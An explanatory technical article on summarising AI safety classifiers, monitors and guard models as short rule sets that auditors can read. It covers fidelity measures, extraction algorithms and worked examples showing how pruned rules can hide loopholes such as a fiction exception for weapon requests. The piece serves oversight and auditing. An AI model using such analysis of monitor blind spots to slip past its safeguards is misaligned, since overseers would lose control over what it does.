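# Distilling learned safety classifiers into small auditable rule sets

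## Safety classifiers and the rules meant to describe them

A safety classifier is a trained model that labels a prompt, a reply or an AI system's activity as acceptable or not. AI companies run them alongside their language models to block harmful requests, to filter replies before users receive them, and to watch AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Most classifiers output a label or a score without giving reasons, so researchers try to summarise a classifier's behaviour as a short set of if-then rules, or as a small decision tree, that a person can read in a few minutes. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, trace the first method for extracting rules from a neural network to 1988, long before the present classifiers.

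Developers also train language models to refuse harmful requests, but Kramár, Engels and colleagues consider current training techniques too fragile to rely on alone (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). A separate classifier is also practical because developers can update, calibrate and monitor it without changing the assistant it protects (*HaloGuard 1.0*, 2026).

### The main kinds in use

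A guard model is a language model trained to act as a safety classifier. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design, which Meta's Llama Guard established in 2023. The model receives a list of hazard categories and a piece of text, and outputs "safe" or "unsafe" along with the categories violated. A current example is Shieldstral, a 3-billion-parameter guard model for text and images that the French company Mistral AI presented in *Introducing Shieldstral*. According to the trade-press report *Mistral met en open source Shieldstral*, its users write the policy they care about as a question in ordinary language, rather than having to pick from a fixed list of harms.

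Other developers give a general-purpose language model criteria to apply, which is known as LLM-as-a-judge. Some researchers count guard models as judges too. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses such a judge in its "auto mode". Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a classifier that checks each tool call, before it runs, for destructive actions such as mass deletion of files. According to The Decoder's *Claude Code's new auto mode tries to balance safety and speed*, the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch and worked from the context of the conversation; after three blocks in a row, or twenty in total, the system went back to asking the user for approval. Anthropic announced in an October update to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that this check would become the default for new sessions on most of its paid plans.

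An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes while processing text. The simplest version, a linear probe, multiplies the activation vector at each token (a word or piece of a word) by a learned vector of weights, averages the results over the whole prompt, and converts the average into a score between 0 and 1. The probe flags the prompt if the score is above a chosen threshold. Probes need little extra computation because the monitored model has already computed the activations, whereas running a second language model of similar size could double the computation for each request. Google DeepMind now uses activation probes against misuse in the public versions of Gemini, though these combine the tokens in more elaborate ways.

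Companies often combine several kinds of classifier. Kramár and colleagues let a probe decide the clear cases and passed only the uncertain ones to a language model. Together, they missed fewer attacks than the language model alone, and the language model was needed for less than a tenth of inputs. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the stack OpenAI uses for its own internal agents, which consists of activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, with human responders at the end. Rules that faithfully describe one layer can therefore still be a poor description of what the whole stack blocks.

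### Policy, classifier and extracted rules

People write a policy, train a classifier to apply it, and later extract rules to describe the classifier. The three are easy to confuse, but the classifier only approximates the policy, and the extracted rules only approximate the classifier. The errors from these two steps won't necessarily cancel out.

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) shows unusually clearly how the AI company Reflection AI's cyber policy was turned into a classifier. A language model divided recorded conversations into chunks and worked through a fixed graph of policy questions for each one. Where an answer was uncertain, the model could explore both branches, and a chunk received a label only if every reachable end point agreed. The researchers then trained a probe of about 350,000 parameters on more than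 a million labelled chunks. With its threshold set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation conversations, the probe caught 93.1% of the harmful test chunks. The same language model labelled the test chunks, so this figure doesn't show how well the labels match the policy.

In this case, explicit rules existed from the start, because the labels came from a graph of questions, which is very nearly a decision tree. But the probe never runs that graph, and may rely on anything in the activations that correlated with the labels.

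Benchmarks show roughly how far classifiers can be from the correct labels. *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared recent guard models by F1 score, a figure out of 100 that combines the share of flags that are right with the share of harmful items caught. On harmful requests, Llama Guard 4 scored 65.5 and the best model scored 83.7. Not all of the shortfall is classifier error. Guard models follow different hazard lists, as Cruz Filho and colleagues point out, so a model can score lower for correctly applying its own policy to a benchmark built on a different one.

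A policy, a classifier and the rules meant to describe the classifier can each treat the same input differently. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) uses the prompt "How do I cut off the heads of some fish I am cooking?" This is harmless under any ordinary harm policy. For example, the physical-harm category that Cruz Filho and colleagues use covers working instructions for violent acts and for weapons, and preparing fish is neither. The classifier in the example still labels the prompt harmful. The explanation generated by the researchers' method cites cutting off heads and distressing imagery as reasons for the verdict, and the culinary context and genuine inquiry as considerations against it.

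Suppose someone extracts rules from this classifier. The rule "if the prompt mentions cutting off heads, then harmful" describes the classifier well because it repeats the classifier's mistake. Adding "unless the context is cooking" makes the rule sound more sensible and give the verdict the policy calls for, but the rule no longer describes the classifier accurately. An overseer who read the rule with this exception would conclude that the filter allows cooks' prompts about cutting off heads, when it actually blocks them.

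Nor does a true explanation always locate the fault. Gajcin and colleagues also discuss a question about building a weapon in the video game Minecraft, which a judge labels harmful despite the game context. They take the explanation to show that the harm criterion was too general, and suggest that the user amend it, for example by excluding fiction. That may be right. But a good criterion badly learned would lead to the same verdict and the same explanation, so somebody still has to read the policy to know whether to rewrite it or to retrain the classifier. (The word "policy" needs some care in this literature. In their paper it means the decision logic encoded in a model's behaviour, and not a document that anybody wrote.)

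Some guard models output a rationale before or after the label. Gajcin and colleagues cite several studies in which such rationales sounded persuasive but had no causal connection to the verdict. Liu and colleagues trained a separate component to write explanations on demand. A language model rated up to 87.7% of them acceptable, but this is weak evidence that the stated reasons produced the verdicts. Even a true rationale covers only one decision, and an overseer usually wants to know about thousands.

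### The vocabulary of rule extraction

Rule summaries are built from predicates, which are yes-or-no conditions such as "asks for instructions" or "the context is cooking". A rule joins predicates with "and", "or" and "not" and attaches a verdict to them. A rule set is a collection of rules that together give a verdict, normally with a default for inputs that match none of them. In a rule list, the first matching rule decides the verdict, so order matters. For example, the fish question passes only if the rule "if the context is cooking, then acceptable" comes before the rule "if the prompt mentions cutting off heads, then harmful". A decision tree is a sequence of yes-or-no tests in which each path from top to bottom amounts to one rule. Some methods also allow rules of the form "harmful if at least two of these five conditions hold". Such a rule looks compact, but this example is equivalent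 to ten ordinary rules, one for each pair of conditions.

A surrogate is a simpler model fitted to imitate another model's verdicts, and distillation is the process of fitting it. The surrogate need not be readable. Cruz Filho and colleagues had Llama Guard 3 label roughly 97,000 prompts and trained a range of smaller models on those labels, with the aim of getting a classifier that runs on an ordinary processor. Their smallest generative model raised false alarms on 3.8% of harmless prompts, against 4.8% for Llama Guard 3 itself. The rates are close, but they do not reveal whether the two models flag the same prompts. Distillation into rules uses the same procedure with a rule set or a small tree as the surrogate. (A few developers go further and let explicit rules make the decision, in which case there is no hidden classifier left to describe.)

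Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the rule set and the classifier give the same verdict. Accuracy is the share of inputs on which a model's verdict matches the correct label. Suppose a classifier labels 85 of 100 prompts correctly, and a rule set agrees with it on 90. The rule set's accuracy can then be anywhere from 75% to 95%, depending on whether the classifier was right or wrong on the ten prompts where they disagree. At 95%, the rule set would be the better filter, but only because it disagrees with the classifier it is supposed to describe. A high fidelity score can also hide disagreement on rare prompts, because it averages mostly over common ones.

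Methods for extracting rules differ in how much of the classifier they use. El Mekkaoui and colleagues restate the standard division, which goes back to a 1995 survey by Andrews, Diederich and Tickle. Pedagogical methods, or black-box extraction, fit rules to the network's inputs and outputs alone. Decompositional methods, or extraction from internals, find rules for each hidden and output unit, then chain these into rules that run from input to verdict. Eclectic methods combine the two by examining the network's units but stating their rules directly in terms of inputs and outputs.

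The survey was written with small networks in mind, and unit-by-unit extraction assumes that each unit is, in effect, either on or off. A guard model with billions of parameters has too many units for anyone to read a rule for each one. The division between black-box extraction and extraction from internals is still useful because the two need different levels of access. Black-box extraction needs only permission to send prompts and record verdicts, while extraction from internals needs the model itself. Activation probes fit this division a little awkwardly because they take activations as input, so a rule about the words of a prompt describes the probe and the monitored language model together.

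### Who reads the rules, and for what

A company's safety team, outside auditors and regulators might use a rule summary to oversee a classifier. The safety team can normally query the classifier as often as it likes and inspect its internals, while auditors and regulators have whatever access a contract or law gives them.

One such law is Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in July 2026. It is the first state law to require independent audits of frontier AI developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The audit requirement applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. From 1 January 2028, they must hire an auditor every year, and neither side may have a financial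 interest in the other. The auditor receives all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, assesses the developer's internal controls in detail, and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's requirements for a published safety framework. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general receive a redacted copy of the report.

The framework that the Act requires must describe how the developer mitigates catastrophic risks and how it uses third parties to assess whether the mitigations work. The Act does not mention classifiers or rule summaries, but a classifier that blocks requests about biological weapons is clearly a mitigation. It would be reasonable for an auditor to ask what such a classifier blocks, and for the developer to answer with a page of rules.

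How accurate a rule summary has to be depends on how the auditor uses it. A single true rule may be enough to find a fault. If the summary contains the rule about cutting off heads, the auditor can test the classifier on fifty new prompts about cutting the heads off fish, chickens and cabbages. If the classifier flags them, the fault is real, even if the rest of the summary is inaccurate.

A moderator who wants to predict which posts a filter will remove needs rules that agree with the classifier on typical posts and that the moderator can apply correctly by hand. Occasional wrong predictions are tolerable.

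Certifying a classifier's behaviour means vouching for how it handles inputs that nobody has tried. Even if the rule set contains a rule that blocks every request for help with making a nerve agent, the classifier itself may not block them all. A moderator would hardly be troubled if the rules and the classifier disagreed on ten prompts in ten thousand, but if those ten were nerve agent requests that the classifier allowed, a certificate that it blocks all such requests would be false.

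## How rules are extracted from a classifier's inputs and outputs

Black-box extraction uses only a classifier's inputs and verdicts, so it works the same way for a probe, a guard model or a whole stack of filters. Hailesilassie (2016), in *Rule Extraction Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks*, recommended it for deep networks because it doesn't use a network's internals, so extra hidden layers make no difference. Only one of the fourteen extraction algorithms in that review's summary table targeted deep networks.

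### The steps

The researcher first collects inputs. Logged traffic is the natural choice if the rules are meant to describe what happens to real users. However, the logs may contain few harmful messages, and many different rules will fit a few flagged messages equally well. *Interpreting Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Security via Rule Extraction*, by Li, Li and colleagues, deals with an extreme version of this problem, where the only data available are normal network traffic. Their method sorts the traffic into groups and draws the smallest box that encloses each group. It then pushes the sides of each box outwards, querying the detector as it goes, until it reaches a point that the detector classifies as anomalous. The sides of the final boxes become the rules.

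The classifier then labels every input, and its verdicts replace any human labels.

Next, somebody has to choose the predicates. In a table of patient records, these come directly from the columns ("age over 50", "takes insulin"). Messages have no columns, which causes most of the problems discussed at the end of this section.

A learning algorithm picks the predicates that best separate flagged from unflagged inputs and arranges them as a tree or a set of rules. The result is often far too large to read, so the researcher prunes it, accepting some loss of fidelity to the classifier.

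Finally, the researcher measures fidelity on inputs that were not used to fit the rules. *Rule Learning in a Nutshell* (Fürnkranz, 2012) shows why with a learner that writes one rule for each positive example, listing all its attributes, and calls everything else negative. These rules classify the training examples perfectly but are useless on new ones. More sensible learners have a milder form of the same fault. In the chapter's toy problem, predicting what car somebody drives, the learned rules get 17 of 18 training examples right but only 5 of 6 new ones. An extraction researcher can label each new input with a single query to the classifier, so there is little reason to use a small test set.

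### A worked example

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 messages and three predicates: the message names a weapon (W), it asks for instructions (I), and it is fictional (F). The classifier's verdicts are as follows.

| Messages | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| W and I, not F | 120 | 120 |
| W and I and F | 80 | 0 |
| W, not I (50 are F) | 200 | 0 |
| Not W (300 are I, 150 are F) | 600 | 0 |

The table shows that the classifier flags exactly the messages that are W and I but not F. A tree learner has to recover this rule one test at a time, usually choosing each test by Gini impurity. For two verdicts, Gini impurity is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of a group that the classifier flags. This is the chance that two messages drawn at random from the group, with replacement, have different verdicts. It is 0 when all verdicts are the same and 0.5 when they are evenly split.

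For all 1,000 messages, p is 0.12, so the impurity is 2 × 0.12 × 0.88 = 0.211. Splitting on W gives a group of 400 with p = 0.3 and impurity 0.42, and a group of 600 with impurity 0. Weighted by group size, the impurity after the split is 0.4 × 0.42 = 0.168, which is 0.043 lower than before. Splitting on either of the other two predicates reduces impurity by less.

| First test | Flagged if yes | Flagged if no | Impurity after split | Fall |
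|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 120 of 400 | 0 of 600 | 0.168 | 0.043 |
| I | 120 of 500 | 0 of 500 | 0.182 | 0.029 |
| F | 0 of 280 | 120 of 720 | 0.200 | 0.011 |

The tree therefore tests W first. Among the 400 weapon messages, testing I lowers the impurity from 0.42 to 0.24, while testing F lowers it only to 0.33, so the tree tests I second. That leaves 200 messages that name a weapon and ask for instructions, and testing F separates them perfectly. The full tree has three tests and a fidelity of 100%.

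If the researcher allows only two tests, the last group holds 120 flagged messages and 80 unflagged ones, and the tree gives the whole group the majority verdict. The extracted rule is "if W and I, then flag". It agrees with the classifier on 920 of the 1,000 messages, a fidelity of 92%, but omits the exception for fiction. Somebody who read this rule would conclude that the filter blocks thriller writers, when it lets through all their messages. With only one test, the majority verdict in both groups is "acceptable", because the classifier flags just 30% of weapon messages. The tree then flags nothing, yet its fidelity is 88%.

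Pruning is likely to remove exceptions first. An exception matters only for inputs that already meet the rest of the rule, so its predicate is a weak first test and tends to end up near the bottom of the tree. Printing the counts beside each verdict, as in "Flag (120 of 200)", is a simple safeguard that at least lets readers see that something is missing.

### Algorithms that generate new inputs

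An ordinary tree learner runs short of data as it moves down the tree. In the example, it has 1,000 messages for choosing the first test, 400 for the second and 200 for the third. After ten tests that each halve the data, about one message would be left. Extraction can avoid this shortage because the classifier can label any new input.

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) describes TREPAN, an algorithm that builds a decision tree to approximate a trained network. TREPAN considers a minimum number of inputs (1,000 in the paper's experiments) before it chooses each test in the tree. If too few training examples reach that point, it generates random inputs that satisfy the tests leading there and has the network label them.

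To generate an input, TREPAN draws each feature separately, according to how common its values are in the training data. The generated inputs can therefore lose correlations between features that exist in real data. In the weapon example, 28% of all messages are fictional, but 40% of weapon messages that ask for instructions are. TREPAN would therefore generate too few fictional messages at that point in the tree, which is the only point where fiction matters.

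To choose where to grow the tree next, TREPAN scores each unfinished branch by multiplying the share of inputs that reach it by the share of those inputs on which the tree and the network disagree. With two tests in place, the branch for "W and I" scores 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 and the others score 0, so TREPAN would expand that branch next. This is a sensible way to raise fidelity quickly, but it leaves rare disagreements until last, and the tree may reach its size limit before TREPAN gets to them.

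A single TREPAN test can combine several conditions in the form "at least m of these n conditions". TREPAN starts from the best single condition and tries adding others, with or without raising m. On the weapon messages it would begin with W, move to "both of W and I", and then to "all three of W, I and not F", which separates the verdicts perfectly. A TREPAN tree limited to one test would therefore keep the exception that the ordinary tree lost when limited to two. The size of a tree can be measured in tests or in conditions, and Craven and Shavlik reported both.

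TREPAN, which grows a decision tree to imitate a neural network, was tested on four problems: heart disease, congressional votes, and two on DNA sequences. The trees had about nine to twelve tests and agreed with the networks on 85.7% to 95.9% of held-out examples. On the largest problem, recognising the parts of DNA that code for proteins, TREPAN's tree had 10 tests and an accuracy of 91.4%. A standard learner trained on the correct labels grew a tree with 155 tests and an accuracy of 90.3%. However, the networks had at most 40 hidden units, so these results are poor evidence about a guard model with billions of parameters.

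With the settings in these experiments, TREPAN stops dividing a branch once it estimates with sufficient confidence that at least 95% of the inputs there have the same verdict. A loophole in a safety classifier that covers one input in fifty on that branch is therefore too small to trigger another split.

Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) generate inputs more realistically in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*. They first fit a probability distribution to the training data, using a mixture of bell curves that can represent several clusters of similar inputs. For each branch, the algorithm restricts this distribution to inputs that satisfy the tests leading to that branch, draws new inputs from it, and has the model label them. It then chooses the test that most reduces the Gini impurity, weighted by the share of inputs that reach the branch. An older method, born-again trees,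 draws from the whole distribution and discards inputs that don't reach the branch. If one input in a thousand reaches a branch, that method needs about a million draws to keep a thousand.

On all twelve benchmark problems, the trees of Bastani and colleagues imitated the original model better than ordinary trees fitted to the existing data, though the margin varied a good deal. They measured fidelity on the classification problems by F1 score, on a scale from 0 to 1. For one prostate cancer model, the score rose from 0.818 with ordinary trees to 0.900 with theirs, but for one model of skin diseases it rose only from 0.967 to 0.970.

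They also prove that, as the number of samples grows, the extracted tree converges to the tree that the same procedure would build with unlimited queries. The theorem does not guarantee that this tree is close to the model. In the weapon example, a tree of two tests would stay at 92% even with unlimited queries.

The theorem does guarantee that repeated extractions will give the same tree, given enough samples. To see how many samples this takes, ten trees were extracted from one model of diabetes risk and compared in pairs. With 2,000 samples, 52% of the corresponding tests were identical, and with 20,000 samples, 67% were. Even with the larger sample, two auditors who followed the same procedure could get trees that differ in a third of their tests.

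A predicate that is missing from an extracted tree can still affect the model's predictions. In their workshop paper *Interpretability via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) trained ten models to predict students' grades on a 20-point scale, with gender among the features, and extracted a tree from each. Gender appeared in seven of the trees, always below the students' other grades or past failures. For those seven models, the average prediction for male and female students differed by 0.31 to 0.70 points. For the three models whose trees left gender out, it still differed by 0.11 to 0.32 points, so the omission meant only that gender's effect was fairly small.

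### Trustee

Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, built Trustee to help network operators find out whether a traffic classifier relies on shortcuts, and found that several published classifiers did. Trustee normally starts from the classifier's training data, labeled with the classifier's own predictions, and never generates new inputs. It runs two nested loops.

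The inner loop works as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of the data (the authors suggest 30%) and split it into a training part and a test part.
2. Fit an ordinary decision tree to the training part.
3. Find the test inputs on which the tree and the classifier disagree, and add them to the data again with the classifier's verdicts, so that later trees are more likely to get them right.

After about 50 rounds, Trustee keeps the tree with the highest fidelity and prunes it to the k branches that cover the most inputs. The outer loop repeats this process, ten times by default, and outputs the pruned tree that agrees most with the others on average.

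Jacobs and colleagues tested these parts separately. Retraining on disagreements made no real difference for two classifiers that small trees could imitate. For a third, whose trees had up to 1,491 nodes, retraining cut tree size by roughly a fifth and raised fidelity by 2 to 3%.

The outer loop is there because a single run can go wrong. In 50 runs of the procedure without it, most of the trees agreed closely with one another, but in a few runs average agreement fell to about 80%. Choosing the most typical tree avoids giving an operator one of these outliers. It can't remove an error that all ten trees share, and shared errors are quite possible because the trees are all trained on the same data.

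Keeping the top k branches lets people set k to the number of rules they are prepared to read. One tree had 899 nodes before pruning, and its top three branches fitted in a small diagram. In the weapon example, the four branches cover 600, 200, 120 and 80 messages, and setting k = 3 again removes the exception for fiction.

The authors consider the smallest branches to be mostly overfitting, which is safe to ignore when looking for the main patterns in a classifier's behavior. That is reasonable for their purpose, because one heavily used shortcut is enough to discredit a classifier. An overseer who wants to know what a filter lets through can't safely ignore small branches, because a loophole may well be one of them. The overseer could rank branches by the harm they might allow instead of by the number of inputs they cover, but someone would have to judge that harm.

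### Learning one rule at a time

Rule learners focus on one verdict, usually "flag". Most use sequential covering, which Fürnkranz traces back to the 1960s. The algorithm learns one rule that covers many flagged inputs and few others, removes the inputs the rule covers, and learns the next rule from what remains. It stops when no flagged inputs are left or when new rules are no longer good enough.

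Each rule starts with no conditions and gains one at a time. A simple approach is to add whichever condition gives the rule the highest precision, which is the share of its matching inputs that the classifier flags. In the weapon example, W alone has a precision of 30%, I has 24% and "not F" has 17%, so the rule begins with W. Adding I raises precision to 60%, and adding "not F" raises it to 100%. The resulting rule matches all 120 flagged messages, so the algorithm stops after one rule.

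FOIL, which Ross Quinlan published in 1990, works in this way but handles noise poorly. In an experiment on chess endgames with deliberately corrupted labels, its rule sets kept growing as the number of examples grew, because it was adding rules to fit the errors. Extraction can run into the same problem even though a classifier normally gives the same verdict each time it is given the same message. Two different messages can match on every predicate and still get different verdicts, which a rule learner cannot distinguish from noise.

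*Fast Effective Rule Induction* (Cohen, 1995) introduced RIPPER, which Fürnkranz credits as the first rule learner to deal effectively with overfitting. RIPPER grows each rule on two thirds of the remaining data. It then removes conditions from the end of the rule if that improves the rule's score on the other third. The score is (p − n)/(p + n), where p is the number of flagged inputs the rule covers and n the number of unflagged ones. In the weapon example, the full rule scores 1, while "W and I" scores (120 − 80)/200 = 0.2, so RIPPER would keep the exception.

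An earlier algorithm, IREP, scored rules by (p + N − n)/(P + N), where p and n are the numbers of flagged and unflagged inputs the rule covers, and P and N are the total numbers of each. This is the share of all inputs that the rule gets right when used alone, which is its fidelity if the labels come from a classifier. Cohen objected that a rule covering 2,000 flagged and 1,000 unflagged inputs scores higher than one covering 1,000 flagged inputs and a single unflagged one. A researcher who chooses extracted rules by fidelity alone would also pick the first rule, even though it is wrong on a third of the inputs it covers and the second is wrong on almost none.

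Cohen also found that IREP tended to stop too early when the correct rule set consisted of many small rules. With only a few examples to test each rule on, sooner or later a good rule did badly by chance, and the algorithm stopped. A filter that blocks dozens of rare and unrelated harms needs this kind of rule set. RIPPER keeps adding rules until the rules and their errors together take much more space to write down than the shortest version found so far. It then goes back over its rules, trying a replacement and a revision for each.

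RIPPER is also fast, which matters when researchers can query the classifier for as much data as they want. A version of RIPPER took 61 minutes of processor time on 500,000 artificial examples. Cohen estimated that C4.5rules, the leading alternative, would have needed about 79 years.

A decision tree can reproduce the verdicts of any rule set that uses the same fixed list of yes-or-no predicates, but it sometimes has to repeat tests. Suppose a classifier flags messages that name a weapon and ask for instructions, and also messages that name a drug and ask for a supplier. Two rules describe it completely. A tree that starts with the weapon test must include the drug and supplier tests twice, once for messages that name no weapon and once for messages that name a weapon but don't ask for instructions. It needs six tests and has seven branches. Fürnkranz credits Jadwiga Cendrowska with pointing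 out in 1987 that rules can be simpler than trees because rules can overlap.

Overlapping rules can also contradict each other, and then the verdict depends on how the system settles the conflict. In Fürnkranz's car problem, one driver matches both a rule for sports cars and one for small cars. Adding up the training examples behind the two rules gives "sports car", by four to three, but averaging the proportions gives "small car". A rule set is therefore incomplete unless it states how to settle conflicts. The simplest solution for a filter is to have every rule lead to "flag" and make "acceptable" the default.

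### Rules about relations

Some behaviour is hard to describe with any fixed list of predicates. Suppose a monitor flags an AI agent whenever it reads a private file and later sends that same file to an outside address. The predicates "reads a private file" and "sends a file outside" are not enough, because an agent could read one file and send another. The rule has to refer to the file:

*flag the session if there is a file X such that the agent reads X, X is private, and the agent later sends X to an outside address.*

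The variable X can stand for any file. A decision tree could use this condition only if someone had already supplied the entire condition as a single predicate.

Inductive logic programming learns rules of this kind. *Inductive logic programming at 30* (Cropper, Dumančić and colleagues, 2021) explains that the method represents both the data and the learned result as logic programs, which are sets of logical rules, and that it learns relations, whereas most machine learning learns functions. One of the paper's examples pairs "inductive" with e, "logic" with c, and "programming" with g. The relation to learn is "last letter of", which a short program can define for words of any length. If only one letter remains, the program returns it; otherwise, it removes the first letter and repeats the process. A tree with a fixed number of tests can't handle words of any length, because it would need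 separate tests for each length.

FOIL, an early system of this type, uses conditions that can compare several attributes or introduce a new variable such as X. New variables make the step-by-step search harder, because a condition like "there is a file X that the agent reads" may separate flagged sessions from unflagged ones no better than chance until a later condition mentions X again. Quinlan therefore made FOIL add certain harmless conditions of this kind automatically when nothing else looked promising. A later system, PROGOL, narrows the search by working out the most specific rule that covers a single example and then considering only generalisations of that rule.

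Researchers have also used another relational learning system, ALEPH, to find relational conditions that an ordinary learner can use as yes-or-no features. A decision tree could then include the test "sends out a private file it has read", and most overseers would probably find the tree easier to read than a logic program.

### Optimised rule lists

In a rule list, the first matching rule decides, so an exception can be stated once near the top, whereas a tree might repeat it on several branches. The weapon classifier becomes "if F, then acceptable; otherwise, if W and I, then flag; otherwise, acceptable." A tree over the same predicates can still express any classifier that a rule list or rule set can.

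The algorithms described so far are mostly greedy, meaning they choose the best next condition and seldom reconsider it. Others search more widely. According to Fürnkranz, a 1995 system called OPUS showed that a complete search for the best single rule was feasible, by never trying the same conditions in two different orders and by skipping combinations that could not lead to the best rule. CBA, from 1998, first finds all rules that cover enough examples and are right often enough, and then selects from them.

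Algorithms for optimised rule lists evaluate each candidate list as a whole. They score a list, typically by adding a fixed penalty for each rule to the share of inputs it gets wrong, and look for the lowest score. They can discard a large group of lists at once by showing that none could beat the best list found so far. In 2017, Elaine Angelino and colleagues published a method for categorical data that guarantees that its result is optimal.

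In the weapon-message example, suppose each rule may contain at most two conditions, and we compare lists by their error rate plus a penalty for each rule. The two-rule list above, which includes the exception, makes no errors, so its total is twice the penalty. The misleading rule from the pruned tree, "if W and I, then flag", gets 8% of messages wrong, so its total is 0.08 plus the penalty. An empty list, which flags nothing, has a total of 0.12. The two-rule list is therefore best when the penalty is below 0.06 and the empty list is best when it is above 0.06, so no penalty makes the pruned tree's rule the best choice.

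This is only a limited point in favour of optimised lists. "Optimal" means that no other list built from the same predicates has a lower objective value on the same data, and a loophole that affects one message in ten thousand would hardly change that value. Bastani and colleagues also found that their trees imitated the original models considerably better than rule lists did, with the largest difference on the task of balancing a pole on a cart. They attribute that difference to having to convert four continuous measurements into 28 yes-or-no features, because the rule learner could not use the measurements directly. This problem would not arise with predicates that are yes-or-no from the start, as in most rule summaries of text classifiers.

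### Why text is harder than tables

Each of these algorithms assumes that the predicates already exist. Fürnkranz lists constructing features as the first stage of rule learning and notes that text requires more elaborate techniques than tables do. Some early experiments on text avoided this stage. Thirteen of Cohen's 37 benchmark problems involved sorting texts into categories, but RIPPER received them as tables, each with between 78 and 130 columns that someone had already chosen.

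In the weapon example, too, somebody had to think of fiction as a relevant property and then mark which of the 1,000 messages were fictional. If the predicates are single words, a program can check them without error, but fictional messages do not reliably contain the word "fiction". People can mark messages for broader properties, but the cost of paying them grows with every message and predicate. A language model can do the marking more cheaply and can also propose the predicates, as in GloVE, the method Gajcin and colleagues use to explain LLM judges. In inductive logic programming, the predicates come from background knowledge, which researchers traditionally wrote by hand. *Turning 30* (Cropper, Dumančić and Muggleton, 2020) describes a shift towards learning this knowledge from data.

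Whoever marks the messages will make mistakes, which lower the measured fidelity of a correct rule. Suppose the marker is wrong about fiction for one message in ten and always right about weapons and instructions. Among the 200 messages that are W and I, the marker will label about 8 of the 80 fictional ones as non-fiction and about 12 of the 120 others as fiction. The rule "W and I and not F" describes the classifier perfectly, but these errors make it disagree with the classifier on about 20 messages, so its fidelity falls to about 98%.

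Text also makes it harder to generate new inputs. For a classifier of patient records, a list of feature values is itself an input, so TREPAN can fill in the values and have the classifier label the record. A text classifier can't label a list such as "W yes, I yes, F no", so somebody has to write a message that fits it. Many messages would fit, and the classifier may label them differently. A language model can write thousands of them, but the rules will then describe how the classifier responds to that model's writing style, which may differ from how users write. Trustee avoids this problem by reusing existing inputs, so it has no examples of feature combinations that nobody has sent.

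The most serious difficulty is a predicate that nobody thought of. If the researcher had never considered fiction, every algorithm in this section could have used only W and I, and the best available rule would have been "if W and I, then flag", with a fidelity of 92%. Pruning produced the same rule and score earlier, but there the researcher can recover the fiction exception by allowing a larger tree. Without a predicate for fiction, no tree of any size will contain the exception. The counts beside the verdict can also help find a missing predicate. If 80 of the 200 messages under a rule have the wrong verdict and no available predicate separates them from the rest, somebody can read those 80 and would probably soon notice that they are all stories.

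## What fidelity scores measure

Researchers usually judge a rule summary by its fidelity to the classifier. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, give the standard formula, which they take from Craven and Shavlik:

fidelity = (1/n) × Σ 1[r(x) = c(x)]

The sum runs over n test inputs. For each input x, c(x) is the classifier's verdict, r(x) is the rules' verdict, and the bracket equals 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't. The formula does not require correct labels, so a researcher can compute it on any inputs by querying the classifier and applying the rules.

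Some papers use "fidelity" for other quantities. Bastani and colleagues use it for F1 scores, and *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (Burger, 2026) uses it for the average squared difference between two models' probabilities. A fidelity of 0.9 in one paper may therefore mean something quite different from 90% in another.

### Rare flags

Most messages to an AI system are harmless, so a good classifier flags very few. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a safeguard that refuses 0.05% of production traffic. A rule set containing only the rule "never flag" would have a fidelity of about 99.95% to that safeguard on the same traffic.

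Suppose a classifier flags 100 of 10,000 messages, and somebody extracts rules that give these verdicts:

| | Classifier flags | Classifier allows |
|---|---|---|
| Rules flag | 80 | 40 |
| Rules allow | 20 | 9,860 |

The rules disagree with the classifier on 60 messages, so their fidelity is 99.4%. A rule set that never flags a message disagrees on 100 and scores 99.0%. Fidelity is therefore only 0.4 percentage points higher for a fairly informative summary of the classifier than for an empty one.

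Other measures better distinguish these rules from the empty rule set. The rules' precision is only 67%, because the classifier flags 80 of the 120 messages that the rules flag. A moderator who used the rules to predict what the filter blocks would be wrong about a third of the predicted blocks. Recall is the share of the classifier's flags that the rules reproduce, here 80%. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.73. F1 ignores the 9,860 messages that both the rules and the classifier allow, and the empty rule set scores 0.

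Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by chance. The classifier flags 1.0% of messages and the rules flag 1.2%. If they did so independently, both would flag 0.012% of messages and both would allow 97.812%, so they would agree on 97.824% by chance. Kappa is the observed agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance: (0.994 − 0.97824)/(1 − 0.97824) = 0.72. The empty rule set again scores 0.

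Burger's own measure, Target-Model Skill, compares the surrogate with a reference predictor that the researcher must specify. For yes-or-no verdicts, it is one minus the ratio of the surrogate's disagreements with the classifier to the reference's. If the reference never flags anything, the rules score 1 − 60/100 = 0.40, meaning they disagree with the classifier 40% less often than the reference does. This is probably the easiest of these figures to explain to a regulator.

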